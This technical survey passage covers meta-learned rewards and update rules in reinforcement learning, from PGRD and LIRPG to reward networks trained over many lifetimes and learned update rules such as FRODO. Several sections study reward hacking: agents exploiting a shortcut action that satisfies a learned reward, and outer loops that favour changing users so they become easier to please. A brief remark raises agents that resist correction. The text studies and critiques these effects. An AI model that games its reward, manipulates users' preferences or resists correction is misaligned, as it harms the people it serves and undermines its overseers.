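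## Meta-gradient experiments within a single training run

A search over rewards has to train at least one agent for every candidate it scores. Gradient methods can adjust the reward while a single agent trains on a single task, which takes far less computation. But the agent then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. If a bad reward leads to bad behavior, the same agent has to unlearn it, because no fresh agent replaces it.

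### A planner whose reward is its only parameter

The first method of this kind was PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), which Sorg and colleagues tested mainly on the bird that looks for worms in three corridors. The bird plans $d$ steps ahead with a model of its surroundings, scores each action, and usually picks the one with the highest score. It learns no separate policy, so for a given model and planning depth, its behaviour depends only on the reward parameters $\eta$. The outer loop can therefore treat $\eta$ as the policy's parameters.

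The reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(o,a)$ of the observation $o$ and the action $a$. The score $Q_d$ then responds to the weights as follows:

$$\nabla_\eta Q_d(o,a)=\phi(o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\,\nabla_\eta Q_{d-1}(o',b^*)$$

Here $T(o'\mid o,a)$ is the model's probability of the next observation $o'$, and $b^*$ is the plan's best action at $o'$. The derivative is the discounted sum of features the agent expects to encounter if it follows its plan, and the agent can compute this sum while planning. After every step, PGRD adjusts the weights to make actions that recently led to worms more likely.

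Sorg and colleagues compared agents that adapted their reward with agents that kept it fixed, under four kinds of limitation. The last comparison used Acrobot, a two-link robot arm that has to swing its tip up to a certain height.

| Limitation | Trials per curve | Effect of adapting the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning depth, worm always visible | 130 | Optimal at every depth, given a separate reward for each observation and action |
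| Model without the walls between corridors | 36 | Optimal at every depth, but learning took over ten times as long |
| Worm visible only from its own square | 260 | Better at every depth, though only slightly at depth 0 |
| Acrobot, with too many states for a full plan | 80 | Better at depths 0 and 6, and best at depth 6 |

In the first experiment, a bird that planned six steps ahead could reach any worm and gained nothing from adapting its reward. This fits the idea that a learned reward makes up for an agent's limits. With a more compact reward, based on how recently the bird had visited a place or taken an action there, the bird reached optimal behaviour sooner at planning depths 3 to 5 but never reached it at smaller depths. In the third experiment, agents with a fixed reward did worse when they planned than when they didn't, because their model was faulty.

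PGRD could overcome the model without walls because a suitable reward can cancel any error in the model. Sorg and colleagues prove that an agent with unlimited planning depth will give its actions any desired scores $C(o,a)$ if its reward is

$$r(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\max_{b}C(o',b)$$

This makes the reward harder to interpret, because the formula includes the model. Suppose the bird stands beside a wall, and the desired scores are 0.2 for walking away and 0 for pushing against the wall. The best action on the far side scores 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a correct model, in which pushing leaves the bird where it is, the reward for pushing has to be $-0.95\times0.2=-0.19$. If the model omits the wall and predicts that pushing takes the bird to the far side, the reward has to be $-0.95\times0.8=-0.76$. The bird behaves the same way in both cases, because the extra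 penalty only offsets the model's error.

Sorg and colleagues report how many worms the birds ate but not the learned rewards. They tuned the outer step size separately for each depth. With the compact reward, the best value ranged from 0.00005 at depth 6 to 0.01 at depth 0. The results are therefore for a well-tuned outer loop and may not carry over to default settings.

### Return settings on 57 Atari games

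PGRD works only for planners. Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients with a deep-learning agent, IMPALA, but adapted the discount factor $\gamma$ and the bootstrapping parameter $\lambda$ rather than the reward. They trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. The table shows median scores, scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Test games began either from positions taken from human play or after a random number of idle steps ("idle starts"). The discount factor was fixed at 0.99 or 0.995, except when the outer loop adapted it. In that case, the outer objective used one of these two numbers as its reference value.

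| Adapted settings | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144% | 212% | 192% | 257% |
| $\lambda$ | 157% | 214% | 186% | 247% |
| $\gamma$ | 233% | 268% | 281% | 276% |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 222% | 293% | 243% | 288% |

Most of the gain came from adapting the discount factor. Adapting $\lambda$ alone changed little and slightly lowered the score with idle starts. The choice of fixed discount factor also mattered a great deal. An agent with 0.999 scored only 115% from human starts. An outer loop with a reference of 0.99 did better than the best fixed value that Xu and colleagues tried, so it did more than automate the search for a fixed value. The reference value still affected the result, most of all when both $\lambda$ and the discount factor were adapted, so someone has to choose the outer objective well.

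On Atari, the agent used one value of each setting at a time, and the outer loop changed it with every update of the agent. Xu and colleagues plot how the settings changed in each game, but nobody knows the right discount factor for each stage of training, so they also built two small problems with known answers. In the first, the agent moves through a chain of ten states and predicts the sum of future rewards. Odd-numbered states give a reward of 0.1, while even-numbered states give random rewards that average zero. A good return should continue past the informative states and stop at the noisy ones. In ten runs with different random seeds, the outer loop learned a high discount factor for the odd states and a low one for the even states. A similar test of $\lambda$ also succeeded. In preliminary Atari tests, letting the settings vary by state brought no significant benefit.

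A further experiment measured how much drift can hurt performance. In the main experiments, the agent's policy and value networks receive the current discount factor as an input, so they can learn what to do under different values. Without this input, the median score with an adapted discount factor fell from 268% to 183%, below the 212% of an agent with no outer loop, so the harm from the changing objective outweighed the benefit of adapting it. One or two settings are easy to supply as inputs, but a reward network can have millions of weights, and there is no equally simple way to give the agent's networks the current reward function as an input.

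Xu and colleagues chose the outer loop's own settings on six of the games and then used them for all 57. They don't report how many runs per game the medians are based on. The outer loop reduced training speed from about 20,000 to 13,000 steps per second.

### LIRPG on games and simulated robots

LIRPG, the method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, learns a reward network while a single agent trains. The agent has four networks. The policy network chooses actions, the reward network computes the intrinsic reward, one value network predicts the combined extrinsic and intrinsic return, and a second value network predicts the extrinsic return alone, which helps the outer loop evaluate the updated policy. On Atari, the networks take in the last four screens as small greyscale images, and the reward network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each available action.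 For simulated robots, the reward network takes in the robot's state and motor commands and outputs one number.

The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards,

$$r^{\text{ex}}_t+\lambda\,r_\eta(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight on the intrinsic reward, not the bootstrapping parameter. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to raise only the extrinsic return, using the one-step meta-gradient. On Atari, $\lambda$ was between 0.003 and 0.05, while the extrinsic reward for a single step could be as high as 1. The learned reward may therefore look like a minor correction, but the agent receives it at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible intrinsic reward at every step adds up to $100\lambda$, or between 0.3 and 5, so the learned reward can outweigh several points in the game.

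The researchers added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps, with five runs each. They picked games on which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. LIRPG raised the score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. Since many of these games reward survival, they also compared LIRPG with a constant bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stayed alive. LIRPG did better than this bonus on every game except SpaceInvaders and Asterix.

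The result on all 15 games is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of another coefficient and plotted the best result for each game, while plain A2C kept its default settings. If the learned reward had no effect and the 24 combinations and the baseline differed only by chance, the best combination would still beat the baseline on any one game with probability 24/25, and on all 15 games with probability $0.96^{15}\approx0.54$. The larger gains on nine of the games are harder to attribute to selection, though selection probably inflated them too.

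The robot experiments avoid most of this problem because they used the same LIRPG settings for every task. They tested five simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark with PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm. To make the tasks harder, the researchers delivered the extrinsic reward as a lump sum every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The learned reward still arrived at every step, so it could guide the policy between those sums. With a delay of 20 steps and ten random seeds, LIRPG significantly improved on plain PPO for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, but did worse on Ant. The survival bonus, which the researchers did tune for each robot, helped on Hopper and Walker2d. LIRPG matched it on HalfCheetah and beat it on the other four robots.

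In another test, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, and the extrinsic reward affected it only through the outer loop. This policy did about as well as one trained on the mixture of both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward must therefore have contained enough information about the task to teach a robot to move forward, which a survival bonus cannot do. Silver and Sutton's proposal is closer to this version than to the mixture, because their agent also learns from a network tuned by the outer objective.

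*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* also briefly examines the learned reward. The researchers took the final reward and policy from a good run on each Atari game, played another 100,000 steps without further learning, and recorded the average intrinsic reward for each action and how much it varied. For most actions it varied considerably, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. Actions with higher intrinsic rewards were also more frequent, as expected of a policy trained on that reward. The analysis doesn't show which situations the network rewarded or how much the reward changed during training.

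The researchers write that more experiments are needed, either to make reward learning more robust or to find out when it helps, and they suggest that tuning for each task might have improved the results. Xu and colleagues point to two possible weaknesses in LIRPG: its policy and value networks receive no information about how the reward has changed, and it uses the same episode both to update the policy and to evaluate the update. If an action happens to precede a lucky reward, both the inner and outer updates credit the action for it. Xu and colleagues evaluate their own updates on separate experience.

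Delayed rewards still arrive regularly, but on a very hard task the agent may never earn any extrinsic reward. The basic LIRPG estimate of the outer gradient is then zero, because it multiplies every term by the extrinsic return, so the reward network learns nothing. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla addressed this case in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022) with ExploRS, a method that combines a learned intrinsic reward with an exploration bonus. The bonus leads the agent to new places until it finds some extrinsic reward that the outer loop can learn from. They report that ExploRS sped up learning in several environments with sparse or noisy rewards.

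### Agents that start with a harmful reward

In the experiments so far, the agent began with the designer's reward or with an untrained network. A harder test is to give the agent a reward that pushes it in the wrong direction and see whether the outer loop corrects it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, did this with cartpole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The agent trains on

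$$r(s,a)+z_\eta(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

where $f$ is a fixed shaping reward from the designer and $z_\eta$ is a small network that decides how much weight to give it in each situation. The weights start near 1, so at first the agent trusts the shaping reward completely.

In the harmful version, the agent loses 0.1 whenever it pushes the cart in a direction that straightens the pole. Ten such pushes lose the agent as much reward as a fall, so an agent that uses this reward unmodified does best by letting the pole drop. Agents that added the shaping reward to the true one performed poorly throughout training, as did agents that used an existing method for converting such rewards into potentials.

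Hu and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the outer gradient. The first passes the weights to the policy as an extra input and differentiates through that input. The second is a one-step meta-gradient, and the third also tracks the influence of earlier updates. In the version of the task with continuous actions, the first method kept the pole up for about 130 steps and the other two for around 180, close to the result for an agent with no shaping reward. With only two actions, the two meta-gradient methods did better than the agent with no shaping reward. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a bonus. The outer loop could reverse the misleading reward as well as discount it because the reward was consistently wrong. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

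The speed of this correction depended on the outer learning rate, which the experimenters chose knowing whether the shaping reward was helpful. They set it 50 times higher for the harmful reward, and for another test with random shaping rewards, than for the helpful reward, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. With the lower rate and the helpful reward, the average weights of the two meta-gradient methods rose only to about 1.5 and 1.8 over the full 1.2 million steps. If they had fallen equally slowly under the harmful reward, they would not have reached zero by the end of training. A designer who doesn't know whether a reward is helpful cannot choose the rate this way, and a high rate probably makes the weights for a helpful reward less steady.

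Hu and colleagues also gave the finished weights to new agents and kept them fixed, training only the agents' policies. These agents learned much faster than those trained while the weights were changing, and ended up performing better than agents without a shaping reward. This is evidence that the weights transfer, at least to a new learner of the same kind on the same task. It also suggests that much of the earlier shortfall came from training the first agents on a reward that was still wrong.

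When the shaping reward was wrong everywhere or right everywhere, a single adjustable weight learned faster and better than the network. When the reward was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left, the single weight did worse and the network did best. The network's weights, mapped over 100 states, varied considerably with cart position and pole angle. Such a map is easier to interpret than a LIRPG reward because the designer already knows what $f$ rewards, and a negative weight has a clear meaning.

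On five MuJoCo robots, the shaping reward favoured low motor effort, which conflicts with moving fast. Results are averaged over ten runs. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods did far better than all the others. Their agents first reduced their effort, following the misleading reward, then increased it once the correction took effect.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* describes similar tests with a more flexible reward. Its method, BARFI, learns separate weights for the true reward and the designer's hint in each state, along with a free term that depends on neither. It estimates the outer gradient by implicit differentiation. In cartpole, the hint rewarded the agent for copying either a good policy or a very bad one. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the hint rewarded either a known good strategy or high speed.

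| Task and hint | Hint added to true reward | Hint used as a potential | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, copy a good policy | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| Cartpole, copy a bad policy | 9.0 | 500.0 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, copy a good strategy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, high speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. It scored slightly less than simple addition when the cartpole hint was good, but it protected against a bad one. The potential-based scores for cartpole look reversed because these hints depend on actions, which the guarantee for state potentials does not cover. An agent that earns a hint of 1 for each of two good actions in a row receives $\gamma\times1-1$ for the first, which is negative whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. The formula can therefore penalize the actions the hint was meant to encourage.

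The researchers inspected the learned reward in a grid world where reaching the goal was worth 100 and the hint gave 50 for every visit to the central square. Two visits to the centre were worth as much as the goal, so an agent could do well by returning to the centre repeatedly. BARFI learned a weight that penalized entering the centre, and the agent went to the goal. The map of these weights is easy to read, but it shows only one of the reward's three parts, and the free term could in principle strengthen or cancel the effect of the weights.

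BARFI begins with a warm-up period in which the agent trains on the true reward plus the hint, even if the hint is bad. In cartpole with the bad hint, the agent recovered quickly once the outer loop started. The researchers also tested HalfCheetah with its usual penalty for motor effort and with four times that penalty. Over 15 trials, all methods learned with the usual penalty, but only BARFI and a variant that unrolls the training history made progress with the larger one. Further experiments varied the number of inner updates and the accuracy of the implicit gradient.

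These are the most direct tests of the kind of correction that Silver and Sutton hope for, and the outer loop did correct rewards that were badly wrong. But it always had access to the true reward. In Hu and colleagues' cartpole task, the true reward was at most one number per episode, which is encouraging because user feedback would also be sparse. Even so, 1.2 million steps at no more than 200 per episode is at least 6,000 episodes, far more than most users would be willing to judge. The agents also treated their current reward as fixed and couldn't hide a falling pole from the outer loop, so the experiments don't address Byrnes's concern about agents that resist correction.

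## Experiments that train a reward over many agent lifetimes

When a reward and an agent learn together in a single run, the outer loop can tune the reward to whatever that agent knows at the time. Training one reward over many lifetimes prevents this. Only the reward carries over between lifetimes, so it has to be useful to an agent that knows nothing. It can also store regularities that take many lifetimes to discover, such as which objects are always bad.

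### A reward network with memory

The reward network of Zheng and colleagues is an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. It processes the agent's whole lifetime so far, across episode boundaries, and outputs one number each time the agent arrives in a state. The policy receives only the current state, so one episode can affect later ones only through the policy's weights and the reward. An arctangent keeps the network's output between about −1.57 and 1.57, so the outer loop cannot increase the reward without limit.

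A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, but the meta-gradient goes back through only five. On its own, this truncation would favour rewards that pay off quickly. Zheng and colleagues therefore train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, to predict how much extrinsic reward the agent will still collect in the rest of its life. The outer loop replaces the lifetime return with

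$$\hat G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\, r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^n\, V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

which adds up $n$ actual rewards and fills in the rest with the prediction. Suppose that an agent tries an unfamiliar object and loses half a point. Its history now includes the object's value, and if agents with such histories usually do well later, $V_\phi$ rises. The outer loop can then reinforce the reward that led the agent to try the object. The value function does not repair the derivative itself, which still omits the reward's effect on policies more than five updates later.

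The outer discount factor is 0.99 per step, so the outer loop gives less weight to rewards further in the future. In worlds where episodes last at most ten steps, it still gives considerable weight to the next ten episodes or more, but little to episodes a hundred away.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward for each of four small worlds.

| World | What the agent has to find out | Episodes per lifetime | What the learned reward favoured |
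|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where an invisible goal is, in four rooms | 200 | Unvisited places, then only the goal |
| Random ABC | Which of three objects is worth most | 50 | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one |
| Key-Box | The same for three boxes, which open only with a key | 5,000 | Fetching the key, then opening a good box |
| Non-stationary ABC | Whether A or C is currently the good object | 1,000 | The good object, until shortly before the values swap |

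In Empty Rooms, the learned reward trained agents faster than the extrinsic reward, whether or not the extrinsic reward was combined with a bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus and a curiosity-based one also encouraged exploration, but both hindered agents once they had found the goal.

Random ABC shows why the outer objective has to span episodes. In each lifetime, object A gives a reward between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while one that knows the values of A and C and picks the better earns about 0.40. The first visit to A earns zero on average, 0.25 less than a visit to C, but knowing A's value adds an average of about 0.15 to each later episode, which makes up for the loss after two. An outer loop that scores each episode separately counts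 the loss but doesn't credit the first visit with the later gains.

In one lifetime that Zheng and colleagues plot, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The learned reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again from the third. If the agent went to C first, the reward favoured A next. It discouraged visits to B throughout. Agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as a hand-written strategy that tries A, then C, and then keeps to the better one.

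In Key-Box, collecting the key earns no extrinsic reward, and the agent, key and boxes start each episode in new positions, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. The learned reward led agents to fetch the key first, which works in every lifetime, and their exploration was again close to optimal.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. A reward network that saw only the current step did much worse than one with the full history. Judging rewards by episode return instead of lifetime return hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms.

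These curves are averages over 30 random seeds, but the comparison is uneven because the other agents began without any knowledge of the worlds. According to the published settings, the outer loop for Random ABC used roughly 250 million steps of experience, or about half a million lifetimes. The experiments are good evidence that a reward can store knowledge about exploration, which is what the researchers set out to show, but not that this knowledge can be acquired with little experience.

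### A penalty shortly before the values swap

In Non-stationary ABC, one of objects A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and their values swap every 250 episodes. Object B is always worth −0.5. Agents trained on the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than the other agents. A few episodes before the swap, these agents began receiving negative intrinsic rewards for going to the object that was still worth 1. Their policies became less certain, and they switched more easily when the values changed.

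The two-action policy from the mathematical section shows how much this can help. Suppose the agent picks A with probability 0.99, and A suddenly becomes worse than B by 1 point. With a step size of 1, the agent needs about 110 updates before it picks both actions equally often, but only 14 if it starts with a probability of 0.9. A few episodes of slightly worse behaviour can therefore prevent many bad episodes later.

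This reward penalizes behaviour that is correct at that moment by the designer's own measure. An observer who didn't know the schedule would probably conclude that the network is faulty or that someone wants the agent to avoid the object. To interpret the reward correctly, the observer would need to know that a swap is coming and that the inner learner adapts slowly, because the penalty would be unnecessary for a learner that could switch at once.

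The change of sign also looks like drift, although the reward function stays the same. One could check for drift by feeding the same recorded history to the network at two different times, since only a fixed network would give the same rewards both times.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captured a regularity that repeats across lifetimes. They didn't test the reward on a different swap schedule. If the network relies on the number of episodes since the last swap, it would give the penalty at the wrong time in a world where the values swap every 400 episodes.

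### Transfer to other learners and controls

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the reward learned in Random ABC transferred to three new kinds of agent. The first had reversed controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. The second had four extra actions for diagonal moves. The third learned by Q-learning, although the reward had been trained with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together. The learned reward was useful to all three. The researchers attribute the results for new actions to the fact that the reward depends on changes in the agent's state rather than on the action that caused them.

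They also compared the reward with two methods that transfer a policy. RL² trains a recurrent policy over many lifetimes, which adapts to a new task through its memory. MAML learns initial weights from which a policy can adapt in a few updates. With the original controls, RL² did better than agents trained with the learned reward, because its policy had already learned to move around the grid, though the reward-trained agents eventually came close. The reward-trained agents also outperformed MAML. With reversed controls, both transferred policies did poorly. An agent with extra actions or a different learning algorithm can't use either of them.

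This is direct evidence for the third sense of stability, that a finished reward still works with a new learner. But the tests all used one five-by-five room with the same objects and the same range of object values.

Varying the inner learner during training can make transfer more likely. In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) learned both rewards and complete artificial environments, using an evolution strategy as the outer loop and training a new agent for every candidate. When every agent in the search used the same settings, the artificial environments overfitted to those settings and were clearly worse at training agents with other settings. Randomly varying the learning rate, batch size and network size during the search largely fixed this. A reward network has less freedom than a whole environment,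 but it can overfit in the same way.

Ferreira and colleagues scored each reward mainly by how many steps an agent needed to solve the real task, with a penalty if the agent didn't solve it. They report that their reward networks reduced training time and worked with types of agent not seen during the networks' training, on tasks that included CartPole and the simulated robot HalfCheetah. These results extend the evidence beyond grid worlds, though most of the tasks are small.

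Unlike diagonal moves, some new actions are harmful. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a reward function with twelve readable parameters by training new PPO agents on each candidate. The function rewards an agent for seeing new views, picking up and dropping objects, and opening or closing doors and boxes. On a task the search had not used, average success over training was 0.457 with this reward and 0.004 with the task reward alone.

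Metoyer then gave new agents an action that made all these needs count as satisfied in the reward. An agent that used it on the first step received the maximum intrinsic return for an episode without contact with the key or the door. On one of the original tasks, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no learned reward. The agents did not simply repeat the action, and late in training they chose it less often than a random policy would. Their policies stayed close to random, and most never learned the task. The experiment covers one reward and one task, but it tests exploitation directly. The action did not exist during the search, so the search could not reject rewards with this weakness.

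### The reward network as a second agent

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) trains a reward over many lifetimes without meta-gradients. It treats the reward network as an agent whose action at each step is the reward it gives. The network draws this reward from a bell-shaped distribution, and PPO makes rewards that preceded good results more likely. The inner learner's updates are part of the network's environment, so the outer loop does not differentiate through them. Saxena and Aggarwal's random rewards avoid the same derivatives in a similar way. This lets the inner learner use any algorithm, but the outer loop's training signal may be noisier.

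Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each new agent trained for eight episodes (4,000 steps) and updated its policy after every four. The outer objective used detailed, human-designed rewards for the training tasks, but the network received only a success-or-failure signal, both on those tasks and on new ones.

On three tasks (reaching a position, closing a door and pressing a button), agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained on the detailed rewards. Agents that received only the success signal made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well on new positions of the goal or object as on the positions used to train it. In a harder test, the researchers trained the network on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door and closing a drawer, and tested it on five others, such as closing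 a door and opening a drawer. The new agents still improved, but they succeeded considerably less often than on the training tasks.

The result suggests that the reward's usefulness depends on how similar the new task is to the old ones, even when the inner learner is the same. It is based on three random seeds for each learned reward, and the researchers picked the three single tasks partly because agents with detailed rewards made some progress on them. Pappalardo and colleagues also trained a network to output advantages, which estimate how much better an action was than expected, instead of rewards. This worked slightly better, with a statistically significant gain on the button task and on the ten training tasks. The study provides evidence about transfer but not interpretability, because it compares success rates without examining which behaviour the reward network favours.

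### How an outer loop can favour influence over future conditions

In Zheng and colleagues' environments, an agent's actions in one episode can affect later episodes only through what the agent and the reward network have learned. A user, however, remembers earlier conversations and may come to want different things. An outer objective that covers several episodes then favours any behaviour that makes later episodes score higher, whether the agent has learned something useful or has made the user easier to please. The outer loop can select for such behaviour even if the inner learner does not plan it.

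Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests for this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift means that a learner's own behaviour changes the inputs it will receive later. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. In their main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

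| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but reduces the next step's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. The discount factor is zero, so the agent should consider only its immediate reward and defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the agent gives up immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

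With an ordinary policy-gradient method, agents almost never learned to cooperate, which counted as failure. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes their learning rates. The agents then often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the inner discount factor stayed the same. They did so more often with large populations and short intervals.

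The same happened in a prediction test with two targets, both zero on average. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected squared error on the current step. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to that error, but it removes the randomness from the other target on the next step. Predictors under ordinary training settled on guesses near zero, whereas those under population-based training often guessed above 0.5.

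Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the outer loop measures results over a longer period than the inner learner does. To test this, they used an outer loop that maximizes the reward summed over a set number of steps. It produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step.

However, population-based training also produced cooperation when it ran after every step and used only the latest reward. The other explanation is that an agent's current policy is correlated with its previous action. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating agents, one of which switches to defection. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5. If one continues the example, both defectors earn −0.5 on the step after that, and the outer loop starts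 to replace them with cooperators. Cooperators survive because defectors earn more than they do only just after a switch.

A test without any outer loop supports this second explanation. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, because its averages mixed the value of an action with the situation in which the agent usually took it. In the cooperative runs shown in detail, the agents cooperated on 80 to 90% of steps. But agents always learned to defect unless the experimenters set the starting state to cooperation and gave the agent one artificial memory of mutual defection.

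None of these experiments learns a reward. Population-based training copies whole policies, which gives it more direct control over behaviour than an outer loop that can only adjust a reward. But a reward with a single parameter would be enough to produce cooperation in this dilemma. If the learned reward adds a bonus $\eta$ for cooperating, an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward cooperates once $\eta$ exceeds 0.5. An outer loop favours raising $\eta$ that far if it adds up scores over two or more steps, but not if it scores one step at a time, because cooperation loses half a point now and gains a full point later. The theorems of Armstrong and colleagues concern agents that deliberately plan to influence their reward, and no such planning is necessary here.

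Krueger and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends news articles to ten types of user. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. The recommender only has to predict which article a user will click. In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60%, and caused less below that. The simulation is crude and its rules guarantee that users change, so it shows only that an outer loop can increase the change under certain assumptions about how fast users respond.

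### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then improves the next agent's situation instead of its own, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. In the dilemma and the prediction test, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents in which the outer loop acted after every step. Those agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the failures of Q-learning.

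In the news recommender, swapping learners between copies of the simulation mostly slowed ordinary learning and did not noticeably reduce the extra change in users that population-based training caused. The users in each copy changed differently, so the best recommendation differed from copy to copy. The method also requires copies that don't affect one another, and more learners than there are steps between outer updates.

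Context swapping creates a further difficulty for rewards trained on lifetime return, because it removes the benefit of investing in one environment, and exploration is such an investment. If agents in Random ABC moved between rooms with different object values, an agent that had just found the better object would leave before it could use this knowledge. Scoring each episode separately would remove much of the incentive to influence later episodes, but Zheng and colleagues found that this also made their rewards worse at encouraging exploration.

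## Large-scale experiments that learn the whole update rule

In 2020, two overlapping teams at DeepMind kept the reward fixed and had an outer loop learn the update rule, which turns experience into changes to the agent's parameters. One team learned the rule within a single training run, and the other learned it over many lifetimes. In 2025, the second approach led to a rule that outperformed the published human-designed rules on Atari games.

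### A target learned within one training run

Many reinforcement learning methods move the agent's value estimate $v(S)$ a small step towards a target $G$:

$$v(S)\leftarrow v(S)+\alpha\,\big(G-v(S)\big)$$

In the simplest case, the target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues replaced this formula with a neural network that can compute almost any target. They called the method FRODO (Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online). Three of them had earlier used meta-gradients to tune only two settings of the return.

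The network outputs one number, the target, for each step in a short stretch of experience. It processes the steps in reverse because each target depends on what happens later. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount factor and the agent's value estimate for the next state. On Atari, they also include the probability of the chosen action under the current policy and under the slightly older policy that collected the experience. The agent moves its value estimate towards the target, and makes the action more likely if the target is higher than the estimate. After five such updates, the outer loop evaluates the agent on new experience with a standard loss and adjusts the network using a meta-gradient.

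Xu and colleagues first tried this on Catch, a game in which a paddle catches a pellet falling down a small grid. The only reward arrives at the end, but the network received just three steps at a time, so rewards alone could not provide good targets. In ten runs, the agents still learned to play perfectly. The network must therefore have learned to bootstrap, using the agent's own estimates in place of rewards outside the three steps. In a second problem, the agent predicted the outcome of a random walk in which the reward at one end switched between two values every 960 steps. FRODO had a lower average error than the usual method did at any setting tested, and its error rose much less after each switch.

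Agents trained on 57 Atari games for 16 billion frames per game, 80 times as long as in the experiments on return settings. FRODO learned more slowly at first than IMPALA, which used the same agent with a conventional target, but its median score eventually exceeded IMPALA's.

In tests on eight Atari games, learning a target was much more stable than learning the loss, the quantity that the agent's updates reduce. Earlier work had used a network to compute the loss, an approach that performed poorly throughout these tests. A loss can push an estimate in either direction without limit. If it makes an estimate grow by 10% per update, the estimate is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. An update towards a fixed target moves the estimate closer to it, as long as the step is small. Xu and colleagues note that training over many lifetimes can recover from divergence in a later lifetime,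 but a single run cannot.

They also added a penalty that favours consistent targets, meaning targets that satisfy

$$G_t\approx R_{t+1}+\gamma\,G_{t+1}$$

Most human-designed targets have this property. With a penalty weight of 0.1, agents learned much faster and scored much higher than without it, but a weight of 1 hurt performance. FRODO's results on Atari therefore depend partly on knowledge people supplied.

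The learned targets changed during training and differed between games. Pong was the only game in which they stayed close to the conventional target that the outer loop used for scoring. Xu and colleagues measured the size of these differences but didn't work out what the network computed instead, so it is unclear whether the changes were useful adaptation or harmless drift.

### A rule trained on toy problems

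The Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG, outputs a number $\hat\pi$ that adjusts the probability of each action taken, and a target $\hat y$ for the agent's prediction $y$, a vector of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The agent then changes its parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;-\;\alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

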